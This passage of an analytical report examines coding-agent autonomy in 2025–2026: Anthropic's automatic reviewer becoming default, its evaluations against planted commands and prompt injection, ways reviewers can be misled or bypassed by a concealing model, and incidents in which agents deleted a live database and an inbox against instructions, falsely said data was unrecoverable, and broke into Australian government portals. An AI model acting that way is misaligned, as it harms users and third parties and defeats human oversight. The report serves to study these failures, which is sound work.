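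If normalization is occurring, we would expect people to hear warnings and carry on, and there is some sign that they do. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, who are the most likely to work under a formal safety standard, also approved more actions without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Ignorance of the risk therefore doesn't explain the lack of review well. But a survey taken at one time can't show that anyone's standards slipped, and people who approve carelessly may run into more incidents.

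Normalization is harder to separate from well-founded trust, because both grow out of a good track record. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they stepped back after an agent had performed reliably, which is consistent with both. Trust is well founded only if the record justifies it, and a single user's record is usually too short to tell. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent did something disastrous in one session out of every thousand. A user with 750 sessions would still have a 47% chance of never having seen it happen, and could sincerely report that the agent had always been safe. At the same rate, the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic has analysed, from around 235,000 people, would contain about 400 disasters.

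## Automatic review becomes the default, March to December 2026

Between March and October 2026, Anthropic turned automatic review from an experimental option into the default mode for Claude Code sessions. OpenAI and Amazon added similar reviewers to their coding agents, but launched them as options. Anthropic published its safety tests a week before it changed the default, so outsiders can check how far the evidence supported the change.

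### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic called Claude Code's ask-first default "purposefully conservative". It offered auto mode as a middle path for people who wanted to start a long task and walk away, and who might otherwise have used bypass mode. It still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

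In early June, Anthropic let customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services opt in to auto mode, and by 10 July every Claude Code user had access. On 7 August the company announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped charging those users for the extra computation the reviewer needs. Users who had already chosen another starting mode kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

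Auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise customers for another six weeks. According to Anthropic's release notes, the new default reached sessions on third-party clouds on 25 September and every plan on 28 September. An Enterprise developer's session in a terminal or in VS Code now starts in auto mode unless she or her administrator has set a different mode. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for the whole organisation.

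Anthropic has been slower to make auto mode the default in its other products. On 22 October it said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change applied to them. That month, auto mode was already on by default in Claude Science, a separate app where the agent can run code and call outside services.

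Anthropic also reversed one of these changes. On 29 September it extended the new default to some unattended runs, which a script starts with nobody watching. By the end of October it had returned them to Manual mode, without giving a reason in its release notes. Manual mode is stricter for these runs because nobody is there to answer a prompt, so Claude Code refuses any action that would need one unless a rule or another program approves it.

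### How an action gets through

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies decides. Anthropic documents many exceptions, but the main steps are:

1. **Rules.** Claude Code compares the action with the user's own rules. A deny rule stops it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running a project's tests, lets it run. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command.
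2. **Routine actions.** Claude Code approves most file reading, and edits inside the project folder, except to certain protected files.
3. **Review.** Most other actions go to the reviewing model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions. It does not see the contents of files or web pages, which an attacker could have written to mislead it.
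4. **Verdict.** An approved action runs without a prompt. After a block, Claude learns the reason, usually just a category such as data exfiltration, and looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list.
5. **Return to prompts.** After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes.

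Users can't change the thresholds in the last step. Anthropic runs a separate check for hidden instructions in the files, web pages and command output that Claude reads, and adds a warning before Claude sees anything suspicious.

The reviewer also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block. But Claude Code doesn't save the instruction as a rule. If it later condenses a long conversation, the instruction can disappear, and the reviewer then no longer applies it.

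The reviewer's block list still reserves some decisions for people. By default, the reviewer stops Claude from merging a code change that no human has approved, and from launching another agent that can act without human approval and outside a sandbox. The list is the closest thing to a written standard of what Claude Code may do on its own, and Anthropic extends it through ordinary software updates.

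The new default affected users differently depending on their earlier settings. Users who had been approving each command now approved hardly any. Those with a broad rule allowing Python commands now had those commands checked. Users who had made bypass mode their default stayed in it unless they accepted the offer to switch. The change therefore automatically moved mostly people who had never picked a mode, including those who still read every prompt.

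### The planted command

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 testers, recruited and paid by a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command didn't run it, because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

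| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two cells in which tester and reviewer disagreed, and the other two follow by subtraction.

Chance can't explain a split of 800 to 6. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them, so requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses only to 110.

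As testers saw more prompts, the share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% to 5%, while auto mode's detection rate stayed level. Fatigue explains less of the testers' failure than this decline suggests, because those who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. If Anthropic had only shown the same kind of prompt less often, it could have expected people like these to catch about 17% of dangerous commands at best.

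People working on their own projects might do better because they have more to lose, whereas a tester may assume that everything in a test environment is disposable. This could explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

Anthropic also did not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this experiment. The 89% figure is hard to interpret without that rate, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic did report that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, had included a block since mid-May, and called this evidence that the reviewer was useful. How well this supports the claim depends on how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

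The test's focus on "clearly dangerous" commands probably helped the model too, since any attentive reader should catch those and a model reads every prompt in full. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test of harder cases, which used 128 variations on four routine maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old code branches and restarting services. The user's goal was clear, but the requests could be vague about which items to touch, and the potential damage from a mistake varied. Claude Code took 253 actions, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

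That test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than today's default reviewer, and the testers made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so its result isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. Anthropic's 11% isn't one either. The reviewer seems to recognize dangerous-looking commands well but is much worse at working out how much a vague request allows. A human check also helps most with vague requests, because the user who wrote the request knows what she meant, but only if she reads the approval prompt.

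### The flagged sessions

For a second comparison, Anthropic took sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

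Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had a lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic checked.

These people were working on their own projects, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the experiment. But they were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and those who turned it on may have been more careful or doing different work.

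The way sessions are flagged could also distort the result. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag. If a block by auto mode triggers one, false alarms would add harmless sessions to the auto mode group and make its share of serious harm look smaller. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common serious harm is in ordinary use.

The two studies have different weaknesses but both favor auto mode, so it probably does better than people who click through prompts the way most users did. Neither study compared it with better-designed human review. For example, a company could ask users about the task as a whole, since their readiness to reject Claude's plans suggests that they may engage more with that question. It could also let a model handle the obvious cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

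### Attacks and what stops them

Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Apollo had held back.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models rather than the reviewer.

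The result for OpenAI's Codex is better evidence that a reviewer can help. Attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The comparison between the two companies' products calls for more caution because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Willison, who had predicted a Challenger-style disaster for coding agents in 2026, responded to the announcement the next day. He fully accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

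He also described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. A software package comes with instructions to download model files before running its tests, but the download tool is malicious and steals any data it can reach. The agent's command looks like a normal part of the setup, so the reviewer has no obvious reason to block it. Willison would rather keep harmful tools and valuable data out of agents' reach.

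His alternative, a sandbox that cuts off the network, does so every time, however innocent the command looks. A model's verdict depends on how it interprets the command and the conversation, so someone may be able to manipulate it into a wrong one. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to offer deterministic guarantees. They add that it would not reliably stop a model that was hiding its intentions, since the model could write a harmless-looking request or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

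Claude Code supports combining a sandbox with automatic review. But a permission mode only controls whether an action may run, so making auto mode the default did not by itself limit what a command can access once the reviewer has approved it.

### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic argues that approval prompts required developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, usually in the middle of other work, and that most developers no longer gave those decisions much thought. By this argument, an automatic reviewer that checks every risky action would protect the average user better than the user's own approval does. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

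Anthropic also had productivity in mind. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. These users chose auto mode, so some of the difference may come from busier teams adopting it first. The company also says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newest models running for hours, and it has a commercial interest in such long runs.

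Anthropic tested auto mode for several months before making it the default, as would be expected if safety evidence drove the change. But it had already released the feature in March as a way to avoid interruptions with less risk than bypass mode. The tests probably do more to explain why the company felt able to change the default than why it wanted to.

### Does a default move people?

In other fields, defaults have a large effect on what people choose. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on average. The effect varied widely between studies and was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation, or when they saw it as the status quo and any other choice as giving something up.

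Both conditions seem to apply to auto mode. Anthropic announced it as the safer choice, and new users have never seen Claude Code start in any other mode. But programmers are unusually willing to change settings, as their allow rules and use of bypass mode had already shown. They can also return to Manual mode with one keyboard shortcut, and Claude Code displays a notice the first time the default puts someone in auto mode.

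The product also encourages people to switch to auto mode. In Manual mode, many prompts for shell commands now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When Claude presents a plan, the first option for accepting it normally starts auto mode too. In September, Anthropic added a recommendation to Claude Code's usage report that estimates how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled. Users in auto mode get much less encouragement to leave it. Even when repeated blocks bring the prompts back, approving one turns automatic review on again.

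The most useful figure would be the share of users who went back to Manual mode after August, but Anthropic's announcement and release notes don't include it. A very low share would suggest either that the default was powerful or that people liked auto mode. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar users with different defaults. Because Enterprise customers kept the old default for six weeks longer, Anthropic could compare them with Team customers over that period.

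The available figures mostly concern the companies' own staff. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode, but it is the default there too. At OpenAI, automatic review accounted for most of employees' tokens in the Codex desktop app by the end of April, about a week after its release. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, so long unattended tasks count for more in this measure, and those are the tasks for which people have most reason to choose automatic review. Still, the figure suggests that many developers will adopt the feature quickly even without a public default.

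Automatic review changes how often an agent stops. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex sessions with automatic review paused for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. If a default moves even a modest share of users from manual to automatic review, people will make far fewer approval decisions.

### Codex and Kiro

Other companies have adopted automatic review more readily than they have made it the default.

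| Product | Introduced | On by default? | What the model reviews | After repeated blocks |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code (auto mode) | March 2026 | Yes, from August for individual and team plans and from late September for the rest | Most actions other than reading, and editing inside the project | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex (Auto-review) | April 2026 | No, as of May 2026 | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
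| Kiro (Approve for me) | November 2026 | No | Actions that none of the user's rules cover | Asks the user after 3 steps in a row with a block |

Codex needs approval only for actions that leave its sandbox. In a snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues scaled to 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside it. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

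OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who answers approval requests, but not the sandbox or its limits. Trębacz and colleagues describe auto-review as a "safer default for deploying coding agents". In May, however, Codex still sent approval requests to users unless they had chosen the automatic reviewer, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026).

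Kiro's version, which Amazon launched on 10 November, gives the user a larger role. The reviewer can approve an action, block it or, if uncertain, refer it to the user. During a week of internal use, it referred about 2% of the actions it reviewed. A person who sees only the difficult cases may pay more attention to each, though Giri and Raina offer no evidence on whether Amazon's employees did. Kiro charges for each review, which gives users a small reason to leave the feature off, whereas Anthropic removed its charge when it changed the default.

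Anthropic is also spreading automatic review to agents that other companies build with its tools. Since early November, its set-up assistant for developers has applied a policy called "Judge risky actions" to a new agent's built-in tools, unless the developer asks for the tools to run without checks. Anthropic says this matches the default in its developer console. Those companies' customers might use an agent with automatic review without ever seeing a Claude Code setting.

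### Imitation, a shared problem or a norm

There is good evidence that the companies had the same problem. Many people at OpenAI, as at Anthropic's customers, had written rules that allowed every Python command, and Trębacz and colleagues found one who had given standing permission to launch a second agent in bypass mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, had built a similar AI approver before Anthropic released auto mode, so people could evidently arrive at much the same answer without having seen it.

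OpenAI probably wasn't simply copying Anthropic. It released its reviewer about a month after Anthropic's preview, and it had tested the reviewer on sessions from March. The designs also differ. OpenAI's reviewer can see the results of the agent's earlier actions, while Anthropic removes them to keep hostile text away from its reviewer.

Imitation is more plausible for Kiro. Its reviewer arrived almost eight months after auto mode and uses an Anthropic model. One Amazon employee welcomed the reviewer because it "closes a major feature gap", which suggests a comparison with rival products. All three products also react after three blocks in a row, but three is an obvious choice, so this may be a coincidence.

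Automatic review is a norm only if people have to justify using something else. The defaults don't suggest this yet, since Codex and Kiro launched the feature as an option and VS Code still starts with manual approval. Developers also don't seem to have to explain why they want to approve commands themselves. But in Claude Code, where Enterprise administrators had to turn on automatic review until late September, they now have to change the setting if they want human approval, perhaps because of a legal duty of oversight.

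Automatic review has made bypass mode harder to defend. People usually used bypass mode because constant prompts made long tasks impossible, and automatic review removes most of those prompts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all recommend their reviewers to people who had switched approvals off, and all three describe running without checks as a risk. If a norm is forming across these products, it is that something should check an agent's risky actions, and that the check can come from a second model rather than a person.

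## How agent incidents were handled, July 2025 to December 2026

If people now expect something to check an agent's risky actions, somebody should have to answer for it when the check is missing or fails. The way a company handles an incident can move the accepted level of autonomy, or hold it where it is:

- **User error.** The company blames the person who gave the agent too much freedom. The autonomy level stays in place, and users have to justify their settings while the maker doesn't have to justify offering them.
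- **A new restriction.** The company blocks the action or requires approval for it. This lowers the autonomy level and concedes that the old arrangement was wrong.
- **A quiet fix.** The company changes something without telling outsiders. The agent may be safer, but there is no public standard for rivals to copy or customers to cite.

Companies often combine these responses.

### Replit's agent and the live database

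In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent could run database commands without asking him. Replit did not yet keep development and production databases apart, so those commands reached the app's live data. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. He restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

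The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within days Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and Masad promised a chat-only mode that would let users plan without risking their code.

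This restriction is new but narrow. In Feng and colleagues' terms, separating the databases mostly reduces the agent's agency, or what it can reach, rather than its autonomy. The agent can still wipe a development database without asking. Replit also didn't conclude that its agent needed closer supervision in general. That September it released Agent 3, which it promoted as its most autonomous agent yet and which could work alone for up to 200 minutes.

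### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing Amazon employees, that the agent had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region in mainland China.

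Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The employees said that a second person would normally have had to approve the change, but that nobody required this.

Amazon called the outage user error, caused by misconfigured access controls, and said it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved. It has a point, because any program with those permissions could have deleted the environment. But if the employees' account is right, the agent chose a drastic solution, and the permissions explain only why it was able to carry that out.

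Amazon's remedy went further than its diagnosis of user error. It made peer review mandatory for its own engineers' access to production systems, but left Kiro's default unchanged. Outsiders learned about this only from the newspaper, two months after the outage. Amazon then made its diagnosis public, and mainly told customers who used Kiro that permissions were their own responsibility.

### The inbox OpenClaw cleared

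In February 2026, Summer Yue connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email account. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on keeping AI systems within their users' intentions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails. Messages she sent from her phone didn't stop it, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

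Nothing in the software prevented the agent from deleting email, so her instruction was the only restriction. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was much larger, and the instruction apparently dropped out when the software condensed the conversation to fit the model's memory. Claude Code's automatic reviewer can lose an instruction such as "don't push" in the same way.

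When Yue asked, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence of what happened, because a model can produce a plausible confession whether or not the instruction was still in its context when it acted.

The incident counts as user error, although in this case the user, Yue, blamed herself and called it a "rookie mistake". The agent reported that it had saved the approval rule in its memory file. That changed only her copy, and it still depended on the model following another written instruction. Public accounts mention no change to OpenClaw's default permissions. If an alignment specialist takes the blame for trusting an instruction, less expert users will find it harder to argue that the software should have enforced theirs.

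### OpenAI's agents and the government websites

In the fourth case, in June 2026, OpenAI was running models through internal training and evaluation without the usual safeguards of its public products. Nobody had installed the agents or chosen a permission mode. One agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into restricted parts of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without being told to. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records.

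Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the early part of the disclosure from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** The agent breaches the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff don't open the message until the following afternoon.
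- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the weakness the agent used is real.
- **23 September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach in New York after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- **28 September:** OpenAI publishes an apology, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).
- **6 October:** OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before Australian lawmakers, and the company concedes that it botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

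OpenAI therefore took 83 days to notify the agency, and had known about the breach for at least 29 of them. The Australian government was slow too. Information Age reports that the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office, although *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026) says it arrived on 15 September.

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. His deputy, Richard Marles, compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not particularly high, and stressed that nobody had asked it to. An inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

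*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the blame. The company said it had wanted to give the government a full account, but agreed that it should have come forward in mid-August. It had also cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, where agents now use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Australian activity for urgent review.

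OpenAI attributed the stronger safeguards to an earlier incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Australian rebuke probably did more to change how the company disclosed incidents. On 1 October OpenAI told New South Wales officials that a model had gathered unpublished fire statistics from a state service, and confirmed this publicly the next day, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). The state government believed that incident also dated from June, so the public still waited more than three months.

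Other developers had similar incidents. According to Smalley and Greig, Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it did not name. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) covers unsuccessful attempts to hack US and Canadian government websites. The evidence pointed to Google and OpenAI agents, but researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible.

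### Which outcomes moved the autonomy level

| Case | Who took the blame | What changed | Outcome |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit | Separate production database; optional chat-only mode | New restriction |
| Kiro, December 2025 | The engineer, according to Amazon | Peer review inside Amazon; same default for customers | Quiet fix at first, then user error, with an internal restriction |
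| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Yue, by her own account | A rule in one agent's memory | User error |
| OpenAI, June to October 2026 | OpenAI | No live internet in the research environments; closer monitoring | Quiet fix at first, then a public restriction |

Only Amazon, which denied that the outage was related to AI autonomy, responded by requiring another person's approval. Replit and OpenAI mainly limited what their agents could access. No company responded to any of the four incidents by announcing that its product would ask users for approval more often by default. The incidents may therefore have helped establish that agents should stay away from live data and open networks, but done little to strengthen the older idea that a person should approve each risky step.

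These four well-publicised cases differ in more than how the companies handled them. OpenAI had no user to blame. Product defaults also do little to explain why people condemned its agents, since breaking into a government computer was wrong, and usually illegal, long before agents existed.

### What 290 reports say about blame

Larger collections of incidents give a better idea of how often users are at fault. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others described demonstrated attacks or flaws. The researchers sorted the causes by who or what had failed, and a single report could have several:

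- **The model** contributed to 168 reports, for example by pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring an instruction.
- **The harness**, the software that carries out the model's commands and enforces permissions, contributed to 218. Often it blocked an action in one form while the agent could do the same thing with a different command.
- **User review** contributed to 105. In 80 of these reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative for a sound decision.

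User review therefore played a part in about 36% of the reports and the harness in about 75%. Some of the user's share is also due to the design of the prompts, which Zhong and colleagues consider so frequent and uninformative that people end up allowing everything.

This counts against "user error" as a general explanation, though the products' true share may be smaller than the figures suggest. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults to developers. People who carelessly wiped a folder themselves have less reason to file an issue. The user category also covers only users' review of actions, so it might not include cases where an engineer gave an agent overly broad permissions beforehand, as Amazon says happened with Kiro.

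In 28 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the model's context, as Yue's apparently did. Even a better model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context, so the fix has to come from the harness or the file system.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It prompts the user in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user responses than the existing set-up, and agents succeeded just as often. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. Having the user review the result of the work instead of each command is a third option besides constant prompts and review by a second model. Being able to undo changes would matter a good deal, since 40% of the reports with a known outcome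 involved permanent loss.

### Overstepping without an accident

Public reports mostly cover cases in which something went visibly wrong. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within their instructions even when going further would do no obvious harm. The researchers, mainly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the agent may look up a programming error on a forum but may not post there from the user's account.

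The test environment was designed so that the unauthorised action was technically possible, but the agent could also finish the job properly and could reach a simulated user, who answered questions but volunteered nothing. Four models were each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). On matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

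The 19.2% figure shows roughly how much restraint the models show when only the wording of a request limits them, as in Yue's case. It does not estimate how often agents overstep in daily use, because the researchers built the tasks from situations in which agents had already done so. It also does not describe agents behind working permission settings, which the researchers deliberately left out of the test.

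Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. If those two groups cover all the runs, agents consulted the user in only about a third of them. The difference is evidence that asking still has some value, though it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may be more likely to ask on tasks where the limits are easier to see. Companies are meanwhile removing most of the occasions for agents to ask.

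The results also suggest that handling incidents one by one will miss much of the problem. In matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often when doing so caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). An agent that deletes only junk mail without permission has still overstepped, but the user may never notice or complain, and no company will have to explain what happened. Normalization of deviance usually develops from harmless breaches like this one, repeated often enough.

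### Ten voluntary practices

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, official US guidance on handling agent incidents. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies call the systems "super intelligence" agents, though their definition would fit most of today's capable AI agents.

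The guidance defines two kinds of event:

- A **control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed, whether to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The policies can be explicit or implicit, and nobody outside the organisation needs to be affected.
- A **near-miss** is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

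An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into leaking a password, the guidance doesn't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

The Australian breach fits the first definition well. The Kiro outage may fit too, despite Amazon's explanation, because the agencies say a control incident can involve an agent exploiting a person's misconfiguration. Under this definition, the agent's actions still matter when a user has made a mistake.

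The near-miss category might also have changed what OpenAI reported. OpenAI said in its published apology, as reported by Smalley and Greig, that activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold for disclosure because it seemed consistent with public access. Information Age reports that the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute shortly before it turned to the Medicare portal. If that is right, the attempt was arguably a near-miss.

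The last three practices deal with reporting. An organisation should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. As part of its preparation, it should also set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents to it.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy such agents. OpenAI is clearly among the intended readers, and Amazon or Replit might be. The guidance is not meant for individuals such as Yue, or for agencies such as Services Australia, whose systems someone else's agent has entered.

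Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices is about coordinating with victims, so the criticism is a little too strong if it means that the agencies forgot about them. But the guidance is voluntary and gives victims no right to hear from the developer, even though they may not learn of a breach any other way. Services Australia did not know about the breach until OpenAI wrote to it, and the message then sat in a general inbox for a day and a half.

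### Did the agencies write down what companies already did?

The agencies' recommendations partly matched steps OpenAI had already taken. On 16 September, about a month before the recommendations, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing unintended behaviour by the company's models, along with six reports. OpenAI had also restricted internet access in its research environments and increased monitoring. The agencies likewise recommend public reporting, strict limits on network access and monitoring for unexpected activity. OpenAI acted first on all three, but that doesn't establish that the agencies copied it, because both were responding to the same run of incidents.

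Much of the technical advice is also older than AI agents. The agencies say they build on existing cybersecurity guidance, and they refer to it throughout. The recommendation to give an agent only the access its task requires applies a long-standing rule for human users and ordinary software. In this case the norm came from established security practice, which AI companies had sometimes failed to follow.

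The guidance on notification goes against what companies had been doing. OpenAI kept the Medicare breach to itself for a month and was publishing its new framework while the Australian public still knew nothing about the breach. Earlier, after Reuters exposed another incident, OpenAI had said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the company had signed a European code of practice that allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code's deadlines may not cover internal tests that affect Australia, but OpenAI could have used them as a starting point.

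Under the first of the ten practices, the agencies list ten technical controls, including restricted access, clear instructions, and ways to shut an agent down quickly. None of them calls for a person to approve an agent's individual actions, and this omission is the closest the guidance comes to accepting the companies' practice. The agencies assume that the organisations they address will have limited human supervision of agents, and concentrate on containing an agent and stopping it when something goes wrong. The guidance covers training and evaluation, so it doesn't endorse any product's default. But it officially backs the view that developers can run highly capable agents without step-by-step approval, provided they have other controls.

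## What formal rules say about agent autonomy, and when they said it, 2024 to 2026

American agencies published incident practices in October 2026, adding to a growing set of official texts on AI agents. Most of these texts are voluntary and date from 2026. The European Union's AI Act is binding and predates commercial coding agents, so it is the best evidence that a rule came before the products. But none of these texts requires the maker of an ordinary coding agent to have it stop and ask the user.

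### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

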